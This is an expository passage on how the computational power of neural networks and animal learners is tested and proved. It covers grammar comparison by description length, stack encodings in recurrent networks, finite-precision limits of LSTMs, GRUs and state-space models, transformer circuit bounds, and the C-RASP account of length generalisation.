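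As Rogers and Pullum spell out, the experiments assume that subjects can't learn a pattern more complex than they can recognise, and that they won't consistently fail to learn patterns within their power. The first assumption is hard to deny, and it makes success evidence for a lower bound on a subject's abilities. The second is much less secure, so failure is weaker evidence for an upper bound.

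A subject may fail because the strings are too long for its memory, or because it didn't notice the pattern. In Rogers and Hauser's example, the phrase "by people who were left" must occur an even number of times in a sentence. A finite-state automaton can easily track whether the count is odd or even, but Rogers and Hauser expect most English speakers to miss the rule unless they are deliberately looking for one. Missing it wouldn't show that English speakers lack finite-state power.

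One well-controlled success can establish a lower bound, but an upper bound needs many failures. Rogers and Pullum say the strength of the evidence for an upper bound depends on how consistently subjects fail and how widely the experimental conditions vary.

### Weighing a grammar's size against its fit

One way to make "the simplest explanation" exact is to choose the grammar with the minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the grammar plus the number needed to encode the data using it. Some researchers train neural networks to minimise a total of this kind. A Bayesian comparison does much the same by multiplying a grammar's prior probability, which is lower for more complex grammars, by the probability that the grammar would generate the data. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so the most probable grammar also has the shortest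 total description.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, used this method to ask whether a child could infer that English has nested phrases. Their data were sentences adults said to a child called Adam. They replaced each word with its part of speech, which left 2,336 different sentence patterns. To set a grammar's prior probability, they treated the grammar as the result of random choices about how many placeholders to have, how many rules to give each one, and which symbols to put in each rule. Every additional choice lowers the probability. With 30 symbols to choose from, for example, filling in a rule with two symbols divides the probability by 900.

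The table gives their results for four of the grammars they designed by hand. The scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, so the total closest to zero is best.

| Grammar | Rules | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of every pattern | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One state, any order allowed | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best regular grammar | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
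| Best context-free grammar | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The list fits the data best, but it is enormously complex. The one-state grammar fits badly, though it is simple. The context-free grammar fits slightly worse than the regular one, by 415, because it gives some probability to sentences that never occur in the data. But it gains 516 on simplicity because it can reuse the same rules wherever a phrase appears. The net gain of 101 makes the context-free grammar more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the regular one.

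The context-free grammars also generalised better. When Perfors and colleagues kept only the rules needed for the 67 most common patterns, the smaller of their two context-free grammars accepted 53 per cent of all the patterns, compared with 32 per cent for the best regular grammar. The one-state grammar accepted all of them, but only because it accepts anything, so tests also need ungrammatical patterns. The regular grammar that generalised most also accepted 107 of the 191 ungrammatical patterns that the researchers had set aside, while the context-free grammars accepted 73 and 84.

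The result depends on the amount of data and on which grammars the researchers compared. The list scored best with only the eight most common patterns, the one-state grammar with 37 or 67, and the context-free grammars once there were 268. Perfors and colleagues searched automatically for better regular grammars and found none that beat the best context-free one, but there are far too many possible grammars to check them all.

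Whether repeated sentences count matters even more. When Perfors and colleagues used all 21,671 sentences instead of the 2,336 different patterns, a regular grammar scored best, by about 10,000. The data were almost ten times as large but no more varied, so fit mattered much more than simplicity. They then tried a model in which speakers sometimes reuse a stored sentence, such as "How's it going?", instead of building it from the grammar. With this model, a context-free grammar again scored best, by 299, although they could only search for an approximate solution. Their model of reuse is a plausible assumption about how people talk, but without it their method favours the regular grammars.

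### How far the verdict depends on the description language

A grammar's length depends on the language in which we write it. The factor of 10⁴³ corresponds to a saving of only 146 bits out of about 40,000, which a different notation for grammars could easily cancel out. Perfors and colleagues accept that a very different measure of simplicity would probably change the result. This doesn't matter for their purposes, because they only want to show that some reasonable learner could discover nested phrases. But a tester who wants to know what kind of memory a subject has needs a result that doesn't depend on the notation.

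Savitch shows how large the effect can be, using the mirror strings with a c in the middle, such as abcba, and limiting each half to n letters. If we allow only finite-state automata as descriptions, no infinite language that agrees with this set has a smaller description than the set itself, so there is no reason to go beyond the finite set. If we allow context-free grammars, the infinite language of all such mirror strings has the smaller description once n is large enough. Savitch therefore treats being essentially infinite as a feature of how we look at the data, not of the language itself. Kornai had used parsimony to argue that the sets of strings in human languages are regular, the opposite of Chomsky's conclusion.

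De Santo and Rawski (2020), in *What can formal language theory do for animal cognition studies?*, object to counting only the size of the grammar. They were replying to Morita and Koda, who had defended context-free grammars for gibbon song because they were more compact, although they fitted the songs no better than simpler models. A context-free grammar can be exponentially smaller than a finite-state description of the same language, but the device that uses it needs a stack. De Santo and Rawski argue that a claim about compactness is meaningless without assumptions about how much complexity this extra memory adds. They are right that the stack has to count, but it adds a fixed amount, while the number of states needed for mirror strings doubles with each letter added to the half. If we have to write an automaton out state by state, the description with a stack will eventually be smaller,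 however much we add for the stack.

For aⁿbⁿ the advantage is less secure. An automaton that handles up to 500 a's has 1,002 states, and its table takes about 21,000 bits, while the two-rule grammar for the uncapped language takes a few dozen. But in an ordinary programming language, the capped version is the same short program with the number 500 added, which takes about nine more bits, so most of the apparent saving comes from describing the automaton with a table.

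A tester can still prefer the uncapped version, because a cap could be anywhere. Suppose the tester thinks that a cap is as likely as not and that, if there is one, it is exactly k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)). The probabilities of all caps from N upwards add up to 1/N. If the subject succeeds at every length up to n = N, the odds against a cap are N to one, which is four to one after aaaabbbb and 500 to one at n = 500. Under these assumptions, doubling the length of the test only doubles the odds. The tester doesn't need such assumptions to rule out a subject that checks only order or remainders, because that subject will accept the right foil whatever the description language.

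## The argument that the class must be proved from the architecture

Someone who tests an animal can observe little except its behaviour, but anyone who builds a neural network knows its equations. Many theorists therefore try to settle a network's class by proof. A proof can cover strings of every length, so it doesn't rest on a preference for simple explanations. But the class also depends on how precisely the network stores numbers and how many steps it may take. The proofs are also about all networks of a given design rather than a particular trained one.

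### Storing a stack in one number

In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can compute anything a Turing machine can. Their network has a fixed number of units, each holding a fraction between 0 and 1. At every step, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units' values and the input, adds a constant, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

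A Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks. One holds the symbols to the left of the reading head and the other holds the rest, each with the symbols nearest the head on top. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other. So the main task is to make a unit behave like a stack.

Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of 0s and 1s in one unit, as the digits of a fraction in base 4. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes first. The stack 110 is therefore 3/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, or 61/64, and an empty stack is 0. Every stack operation then needs only multiplication by a constant, addition and clipping.

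| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 125/256, which stands for 0110 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 253/256, which stands for 1110 |
| Read the top symbol | 4q − 2, clipped | 1 |
| Remove the top symbol | 4q − 2 × (top symbol) − 1 | 13/16, which stands for 10 |
| Check for an empty stack | 4q, clipped | 1, meaning not empty |

Base 4 leaves gaps between the numbers. A stack with 0 on top has a value of at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, while a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4, so one fixed formula can distinguish them. In ordinary binary, the stacks 0111 and 1000 would be 7/16 and 8/16, and the gap between such pairs halves with each symbol added.

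The network also has to choose the right operation at each step. Siegelmann and Sontag did this with addition, though some earlier researchers thought it would require units that multiply their inputs. If c is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", clipping q + c − 1 gives q when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0. The network can therefore compute the result of every possible operation, set the wrong ones to 0 and add up the results. Each step of the Turing machine takes four steps of the network, and a network of 1,058 units can simulate any Turing machine from a description of it.

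The proof needs unlimited precision, because each symbol on the stack takes up two more binary digits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimate that about 15 pushes use up a 32-bit floating-point number, a common format for neural networks. The proof also needs unlimited time, because the network keeps running after it has read its input, for as long as the Turing machine would. In normal use, a recurrent network takes one step per symbol and must produce its output when the string ends. Weiss and colleagues note that even with unlimited precision, this time limit restricts the network to the context-sensitive languages at most, because the simulated machine can use only as much tape as it has steps.

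### What fixed precision does to the result

Korsky and Berwick (2019) proved in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* that simple recurrent networks with a fixed number of bits recognise exactly the regular languages. They can't recognise any others, because each network can be in only finitely many states. To show that they can recognise every regular language, Korsky and Berwick built a network with one unit for each pair of an automaton's state and an input symbol. The automaton for (ab)ⁿ has four states, including a dead state, and reads two symbols, so the network needs eight units.

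Adding memory to a network doesn't raise its language class if the size of that memory is fixed. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point about the neural Turing machine, a network with its own tape. The tape doesn't grow with the input, so at finite precision the machine is no more powerful than a finite-state automaton. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) finds that a recurrent model stays at the regular level when it can call an external tool with finitely many states, but rises above that level when the tool works like a tape. Akhlaghpour likewise distinguishes computing systems by whether their description limits how much memory they can use.

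Weiss and colleagues used a looser kind of finite precision to compare recurrent designs that take one step per symbol. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) describes it as fixing the number of digits after the point but letting whole numbers grow without limit. Under this assumption, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which many people had treated as nearly interchangeable, differ in power.

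An LSTM updates each number in its memory by the rule

new value = f × old value + i × proposal,

where f and i are between 0 and 1 and the proposal is between −1 and 1. All three depend on the current symbol and the network's state. If f and i are both 1, and the proposal is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, the memory holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The corresponding rule in a GRU is

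new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × proposal.

A GRU computes each new state value as a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so the value never leaves that range. To count higher, the GRU has to fit more and more values into the same range, and eventually it lacks the numerical precision to tell them apart. A simple recurrent network that squashes its values into a fixed range has the same problem. One that instead replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged can count, using one unit for the a's and another for the b's.

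Several units might still count together in binary, with each unit's sign standing for a digit. Weiss and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network with squashing can't do this with three or more digits if one symbol must raise the count and another must lower it. Before squashing, switching from one symbol to the other changes each unit's value by a fixed amount, whatever the current count. At a count of 1, "up" leads to 010 and "down" leads to 000, so "up" must give the middle digit's unit a higher value than "down" does. At a count of 3, "up" leads to 100 and "down" leads to 010, so "up" must give that unit a lower value than "down" does, which is impossible if the difference between them is fixed.

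These results imply that the LSTM is at least as powerful as a counter machine, which can recognise aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, while the GRU stays at the regular level. But the LSTM exceeds that level only if its counter can grow without limit. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so the counter stops there and the LSTM, like the GRU, is a finite-state automaton.

The difference between the two designs still matters at ordinary lengths, though the reason has little to do with the hierarchy. An LSTM counts by pushing f and i towards their limits, where small errors in the weights have little effect, while a GRU has to hold its values at exact points in between. Weiss and colleagues trained both on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. Their LSTM was reliable up to about n = 256, whereas their GRU made mistakes from n = 39.

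### Linear updates and the choice of arithmetic

Many newer recurrent designs use a linear update, which lets a computer process all positions in a string in parallel during training. State-space models such as Mamba are the best-known examples. In Mamba, each number h in the state becomes a × h + b, where a and b depend on the current symbol and a is never negative.

Sarrof and colleagues proved that models of this kind can't recognise parity at finite precision. Parity is the language of strings with an even number of 1s, which a two-state automaton can recognise. On a long run of 1s, the model repeats the same update. Multiplying by a non-negative number preserves order, so h can't rise at one step and fall at another. It either settles towards a limit or keeps growing, and eventually rounding makes consecutive steps indistinguishable, while the correct answer keeps alternating between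 yes and no.

They also found that the regular languages these models can handle are the star-free ones, which don't require counting modulo some number, such as checking whether a count is odd or even. The language (ab)ⁿ is star-free because it contains exactly the strings that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a simple remedy by allowing a to be negative. If each 1 changes h to 1 − h and each 0 leaves h unchanged, h tracks the parity. They also extended the impossibility proof to linear models that mix the numbers in their state, and showed that some of these models, with negative factors, can recognise every regular language. *Yggdrasil* (2026) covers every finite-state automaton differently, by having each layer select one update from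 a stored bank.

The impossibility result also depends on the type of arithmetic. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, confirm it for floating-point numbers but give a counterexample for integers that wrap around. With four bits, the integers run from 0 to 15 and then start again at 0. Their model starts at 15 and adds 8 for every 1 in the string, so each 1 switches its state between 15 and 7. The model recognises parity even though the factor a is always 1 and therefore never negative.

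A model that updates each number separately cannot check whether the count of 1s is a multiple of three in either floating-point or wraparound integer arithmetic, even if it has many layers and allows negative factors. In floating-point arithmetic, each update either preserves the order of the numbers or reverses it, so repeating an update can make a number alternate between two values but never cycle through three. With wraparound integers, repeating an update can produce longer cycles, but their lengths are always powers of two.

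Nowak and colleagues conclude that a theorem about a network is partly about the network's arithmetic. Even the order of operations can matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Some hardware changes the order between runs, so a network running on it may not compute a fixed function of its input.

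Other theorists let the precision grow with the length of the string. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that Mamba-like models can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length, but only regular languages if the number of bits is fixed. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear recurrent networks under similar assumptions. If some widely believed conjectures about computational complexity are true, nonlinear networks can solve problems that linear ones can't, but are harder to run in parallel.

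### Why transformers rarely learn parity

Transformers, the design behind most large language models, process all positions at once in each layer instead of passing a state from one symbol to the next. Each position receives weighted averages of the values at other positions, a process called attention. Sarrof and colleagues note that transformers can express parity in principle but are very hard to train to recognise it.

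We can build a simplified transformer for parity by hand. Suppose a string has n symbols, of which k are 1s. In the first layer, every position averages over the whole string and so obtains k/n. Position i also has the numbers i/n and 1/n, which mark its place in the string. Let r(x) be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, a function that the units in a transformer can easily compute. Then

r(k − i + 1) − 2r(k − i) + r(k − i − 1)

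is 1 if i equals k and 0 at every other position. The units work with k/n and i/n instead of k and i, so they get 1/n at position k. In the second layer, the network averages these results over all positions, counting odd positions as positive and even positions as negative. The average is 1/n² if k is odd and −1/n² if k is even, or zero if the string has no 1s, so the network accepts the string unless the average is positive.

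This works for every n if the arithmetic is exact, but with 100 symbols the answer depends on a difference from zero of one part in 10,000. A tiny error in one weight could easily outweigh it. Later units could magnify the difference, but they would magnify the error too.

Parity is hard for transformers because it is as sensitive to single symbols as a language can be. Changing any symbol in any string reverses the answer, whereas changing one symbol affects whether a string has more 1s than 0s only if the counts are nearly equal. When a transformer averages over n positions, each symbol contributes only about 1/n of the result. Attention can give a few symbols more weight, but not all of them at once. To compute parity, the network therefore has to turn very small differences into opposite answers, and it has to magnify them more as the string gets longer.

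Sarrof and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can represent parity only in "sharp minima", settings of the weights where the error is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Training adjusts the weights in small, noisy steps and tends to settle where slight changes do little harm, so it is unlikely to find such a setting or stay there. This also helps explain why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings usually fails on longer ones, since a magnification of each symbol's effect that is just enough for 40 symbols is too little for 400.

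A recurrent network that changes h to 1 − h at every 1 avoids this difficulty, because the effect of a symbol doesn't shrink as the string gets longer. When Grazzi and colleagues allowed negative factors, their linear models learned parity from strings of up to 40 symbols and scored perfectly on strings of up to 256.

### What expressivity theorems can tell a tester

A proof that some setting of the weights recognises a language is weak evidence about any trained network. Transformers can express parity, for example, but have trouble learning it. Expressivity theorems also haven't predicted very well which languages transformers learn. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, point out that transformers learn languages both inside and outside each of the classes that earlier expressivity results identified. They get better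 predictions from C-RASP, a small language of counting operations that can't express parity.

A proof that no setting of the weights works is more useful, because it covers every network of that design, however it was trained. This kind of upper bound is hard to establish with behavioural tests, since a subject can fail for many reasons. A tester who knows that Mamba can't recognise parity at all lengths can be sure that a Mamba network with a perfect score on short strings will fail on some longer ones.

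But such a proof may not explain failures at the lengths people actually test. Grazzi and colleagues describe a linear model without negative factors that adds up the 1s and uses its final stage to check whether the total is even. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, this could work for up to 16,777,216 1s. Yet the linear models without negative factors that they trained did no better than guessing on strings of 40 to 256 symbols, so limited precision can't be the whole reason. Grazzi and colleagues suggest that the function the final stage needs is also hard to learn, because it switches between two values with every additional 1.

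Expressivity therefore only limits what a system could do. Finding out what a particular network has learned requires testing it or examining its weights.

### When a complete description is not enough

Even someone with the exact weights can't always work out the class. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that no algorithm can decide, for every network of the kind they studied, whether a given unit ever reaches the value 0, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any given Turing machine halts. If each unit can only be 0 or 1, the question becomes decidable, since the network has finitely many states.

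The same kind of limit applies to devices much weaker than Turing machines. No algorithm can tell, for every context-free grammar, whether its language is regular. The proof relies on another undecidable problem, which is whether a context-free grammar generates every string over its alphabet. For any Turing machine, we can write a grammar that generates every string except a complete and correct record of that machine running from start to halt. Such a grammar exists because a pushdown automaton can guess where a record goes wrong and check only that place. The grammar generates every string if and only if the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether a grammar generates every string would also solve the halting problem.

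Take any context-free grammar G and consider strings of the form u#v, where u is any string of a's and b's and v is any string over G's alphabet. Let L be the language of all such strings in which u is in aⁿbⁿ or G generates v. L is context-free. If G generates every string, then L contains every u#v and is regular. If G misses some string v, then for that v, u#v is in L only when u is in aⁿbⁿ. A finite-state automaton for L could then recognise aⁿbⁿ by reading u followed by #v. No finite-state automaton can recognise aⁿbⁿ, so L is not regular. An algorithm that tested for regularity would therefore also determine whether G generates every string.

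Richard Stearns proved in 1967 that the question is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata, which never have a choice of moves. If such an automaton accepts a regular language, then a finite-state automaton below some computable size accepts the same language. An algorithm can check whether a deterministic pushdown automaton and a finite-state automaton accept the same strings, so it is enough to try every finite-state automaton up to that size, although there are far too many for this to be practical. No algorithm can make this comparison for context-free grammars in general, because comparing a grammar with the one-state automaton that accepts everything would determine whether the grammar generates every string, which is undecidable.

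A trained recurrent network with a fixed number of bits always recognises a regular language. Identifying that language is decidable, because an algorithm could in principle merge all the hidden-state settings that behave alike, but even a modest hidden state has far too many settings for this to be practical.

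## The argument that the Chomsky hierarchy is the wrong scale for neural networks

Transformers can learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a context-sensitive language, well enough to handle strings longer than those in training. They rarely manage this with parity, which a two-state automaton can recognise. On the Chomsky hierarchy, aⁿbⁿcⁿ is two levels above parity. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) adds that every level of the hierarchy includes languages that transformers can't recognise. Many theorists therefore think the hierarchy sorts languages by a property that matters little to transformers, and have looked for classifications that fit better.

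Rogers and Pullum had already objected to using the hierarchy to compare species, because it is too coarse where the interesting differences are likely to be. The usual context-free test, aⁿbⁿ, is too hard even for people when the symbols are words, and the usual regular test, (ab)ⁿ, is too easy to show much. They suggest testing for differences within the regular class, which the hierarchy treats as a single level.

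### Classes inside the regular languages

They describe five classes, each containing the one before it. The classes differ in the kind of information about a string that its membership can depend on.

| Class | What membership can depend on | Example not in the class before |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | Whether every short block of neighbouring symbols is on a list of allowed blocks | (ab)ⁿ |
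| Locally testable | Which blocks occur | At least one b |
| Locally threshold testable | How often each block occurs, up to a fixed limit | Exactly one b |
| Star-free | The order in which things occur, as well | A b before any c |
| Regular | Any information that fits in a fixed amount of memory | An even number of b's |

A strictly local device slides a window of fixed width along the string, counting the start and end as symbols, and rejects the string if any block in the window isn't on its list. For (ab)ⁿ, a window two symbols wide is enough, and the allowed blocks are start-a, ab, ba and b-end. Such a device can ban a block but can't require one to occur. With a window of three, for example, every block in aaaa also occurs in aaabaaa, so a device that accepts aaabaaa must also accept aaaa, which has no b.

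A locally testable device records which blocks of letters occur in a string, so it can require at least one b. But it can't tell one b from two, because aaabaaa and aaabaaabaaa contain exactly the same blocks of three. A device that counts blocks up to a limit can tell these strings apart, but it can't always detect the order of letters. The strings aaabaaacaaa and aaacaaabaaa contain the same blocks of three the same number of times, though only the first has a b before its c. Longer blocks and higher limits don't help, because we can always put more a's around the other letters.

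Star-free languages can depend on order, but each has a fixed number of repetitions beyond which repeating a block again makes no difference. Parity doesn't have this property, because one more b always reverses the answer. It is therefore regular but not star-free.

These descriptions don't depend on how a device works. An animal that can distinguish one b from two at any spacing must be sensitive to more than which blocks occur, whatever mechanism it uses.

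The order of the classes reflects what is easy for a device that reads through a small window and adds memory only when it has to. A transformer averages over the whole string at once, so comparing two totals may be easier for it than checking which symbols are next to each other.

### Circuits that work in parallel

Theorists often compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so recognising a language requires a separate circuit for each string length. A circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, measures how long the computation takes if all the gates can work in parallel.

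Three classes of languages matter here:

- **AC⁰** allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. The depth must be the same for every string length, and the number of gates can grow only as fast as some fixed power of the length.
- **TC⁰** also allows threshold gates, which check whether at least some number of their inputs are on.
- **NC¹** allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

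Parity shows what threshold gates add. AC⁰ circuits can't compute it, but a TC⁰ circuit can by checking each possible even total separately. For each even number k, one gate checks whether at least k inputs are 1, another checks whether at most k are, and an AND gate combines the two. A final OR gate combines the results for all k. For 1,000 inputs this takes about 1,500 gates, but only three layers. Recognising aⁿbⁿcⁿ doesn't require threshold gates, because there is at most one correct string of each length and a single AND gate can check every position against it.

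NC¹ contains every regular language. Each symbol in a string defines a table that gives an automaton's next state for each current state. A circuit can combine the tables of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the results the same way until one table remains. A string of 1,000 symbols takes ten rounds.

For some automata, nobody knows how to avoid these rounds. One example tracks five cups in a row, where each symbol swaps two of them. An automaton with 120 states can track the arrangement, so the set of sequences that return every cup to its starting place is regular. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that languages like this one are as hard as anything in NC¹. If any of these languages were in TC⁰, then TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but as of August 2026 the question was still open.

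### Why transformers fall within TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that fixed-depth transformers recognise only languages in TC⁰ if the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the result to values whose number of bits can grow as any fixed power of the length.

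A transformer layer multiplies numbers, takes exponentials, adds up values from every position and divides by a total. The proofs show that threshold circuits of fixed depth can do each of these operations, even when a sum has thousands of terms. A fixed-depth circuit can therefore compute a whole layer, or a fixed number of layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal say the limit arises because a transformer processes all positions in parallel, and suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

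The limit also depends on the type of attention, and falls to AC⁰ if each position can attend to only one other position. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) finds that letting a position average over several equally relevant ones has the same effect as adding threshold gates. But *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) reports an argument that a transformer with a fixed number of bits of precision can't average evenly over a long enough string, because the weight on each position rounds to zero.

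If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track the five cups at every length, although the language is regular. Yet aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not even context-free, is within the limit. Chiang gives a similar pair of examples with formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), where ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Transformers can check that the brackets match, but they can't determine in general whether the formula is true. Both tasks correspond to context-free languages.

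These results apply only to exact recognition of arbitrarily long strings by a transformer that answers as soon as it has read the string. If the transformer can first write out intermediate steps and read them back, it is no longer limited to a fixed depth, and with enough steps it can simulate a Turing machine.

TC⁰ is also too broad to predict what transformers learn. It contains parity, but Strobl and colleagues note that transformers fail to learn parity even on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

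### Programs that count

C-RASP gives a tighter classification. It descends from RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed to imitate the operations of a transformer. A C-RASP program is a list of definitions, each of which has a truth value or a whole number as its value at every position in the string. A definition can check the current symbol, combine earlier definitions with "and" and "not", or count the positions so far at which an earlier definition is true. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. The language has no loops. A program accepts a string if its last definition is true at the last position.

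*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep, where `a` is the opening bracket and `b` is the closing one.

| Definition | True at a position if |
|---|---|
| Lower | The number of a's so far minus the number of b's is at least 0 |
| Upper | The number of a's so far minus the number of b's is at most 4 |
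| Bounded | Lower and Upper are both true |
| All bounded | Bounded is true here and at every earlier position |
| Balanced | The numbers of a's and b's so far are equal |
| Accept | All bounded and Balanced are both true |

"All bounded" is also a counting operation. It counts the positions so far where Bounded is false, and is true when that count is zero. For abba, the difference between the counts after each symbol is 1, 0, −1 and then 0. Lower is false at the third symbol, so the program rejects the string even though the totals match at the end. It rejects aaaaabbbbb because the difference reaches 5.

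The limit of four makes this language regular. If we delete Upper, the program recognises the language of balanced brackets nested to any depth, which is context-free. Moving up a level of the Chomsky hierarchy therefore makes the program shorter.

C-RASP can't recognise some very simple regular languages. One example is the set of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is a b. This is like a one-bit memory, where b stores a 1, a stores a 0 and e does nothing. A two-state automaton can recognise this language, but no C-RASP program can. This is because a program would have to check that no a has occurred since the latest b, and its counts always start from the beginning of the string.

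The reverse of this language, in which the first symbol other than e is a b, is easy. The program only has to check for a b with no a's before it. Neither the four Chomsky classes nor Rogers and Pullum's five can show this difference, because reversing every string in a language never changes its class in either hierarchy.

| Language | Chomsky class | Circuit class | In C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|---|
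| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Context-sensitive | AC⁰ | Yes |
| Copied strings such as abbabb | Context-sensitive | AC⁰ | No |
| More a's than b's | Context-free | TC⁰ | Yes |
| Brackets nested to depth four | Regular | AC⁰ | Yes |
| Last symbol other than e is b | Regular | AC⁰ | No |
| Parity | Regular | TC⁰ | No |
| Sequences that return five cups to their places | Regular | NC¹ | No |

The patterns a C-RASP program can recognise also depend on its access to positional information. Without it, C-RASP can't express some strictly local patterns, although they are at the bottom of Rogers and Pullum's order. A richer version lets a program read nearby symbols and check properties of a position, such as whether it is odd or even. This version can recognise strings of a's of even length by checking the last position. It still can't recognise parity, which requires determining whether the number of a's is odd or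 even when other symbols can come between them.

### From programs to length generalisation

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) considered a hypothetical learner that sees the correct answers for every string of up to n/2 symbols. From the transformers that can read n symbols and match all these answers, it picks one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly so. Their measure of simplicity penalises extra layers, high precision, large weights and attention that depends on distant positions. They proved that if the richer version of C-RASP can express the language, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on every string of up to n symbols.

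The proof resembles Gold's argument about learning from labelled examples. The penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms to consider. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some string, so once n is large enough, only correct ones remain. The theorem doesn't give the value of n, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute a general bound on n from the size of the program.

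For many tasks outside C-RASP, Huang and colleagues use an argument about how much information can pass from one half of a string to the other. The transformers in their theory can summarise the first half with a fixed number of totals. If the first half has 1,000 symbols, each total takes about ten bits, so 20 totals carry only about 200 bits. If there are two possible symbols, checking whether the second half is an exact copy requires all 1,000 bits. A transformer must therefore become more complex to copy longer strings. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) concludes that if training favours simple solutions, networks are unlikely to generalise on such tasks.

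This idealized learner sees every string up to a given length and always finds a nearly optimal transformer, while real training uses a sample of strings and adjusts weights in small steps. The theorem also doesn't prove that transformers must fail on languages outside C-RASP. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the classification predicts real training.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They used 17 regular languages from *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020), which had found that transformers did worse than LSTMs on many regular languages. At each step the network had to predict which symbols could come next, and a single mistake made the whole string count as wrong. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages, and the transformers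 generalised on these. They proved that no C-RASP program exists for the other four, on which the transformers failed.

The predictions also held for eight algorithmic tasks. Transformers could copy longer strings than they had trained on if no symbol occurred twice, but not if symbols repeated. When every symbol is different, the network can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and copy the one after it. If that symbol occurs more than once, the network may find the wrong occurrence.

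Huang and colleagues chose the network's size and training settings partly by how well it did on strings of up to 100 symbols, so only the results on strings of 101 to 150 symbols are a fair test of generalisation. Seventeen languages is also a small sample, and at the time someone had to work out by hand a program for each language or a proof that none existed.

### Which regular languages are in C-RASP

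In August 2026 Yang and colleagues published a method that decides, for any regular language, whether C-RASP without positional information can express it. The method's running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the states of the language's smallest automaton. That number is always finite, but it can be as high as 46,656 for an automaton with six states.

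Older theory wasn't much help. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that one-bit memories and reversible parts, such as counters that wrap around, are enough to build every finite automaton. C-RASP can express neither kind of part, as the examples of the last b and parity show, and its own basic part, a counter with no upper limit, isn't a finite automaton. Yang and colleagues therefore developed a similar theory in which the parts are unbounded counters, each able to use the values of the ones before it.

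The main example is a pair of languages that look almost the same. Strings in (ab+bbaa)\* are made of any number of blocks, each either ab or bbaa. In (ab+aabb)\* the blocks are ab and aabb. Only the first language is in C-RASP, even though its smallest automaton has six states and the second's has five.

We can see why by trying to track the current block with counts. For (ab+bbaa)\*, the first count is the number of a's minus the number of b's. At each position, the second count goes up by 1 if the first count is −1 and down by 2 if it is −2.

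| Read so far in the current block | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 1 |
| bb | −2 | −1 |
| bba | −1 | 0 |

Each row has a different pair of counts, and any wrong symbol gives a pair that isn't in the table. For example, a wrong a after b gives the pair 0 and 1. A C-RASP program can therefore accept a string if the pair is in the table at every position and both counts are 0 at the end.

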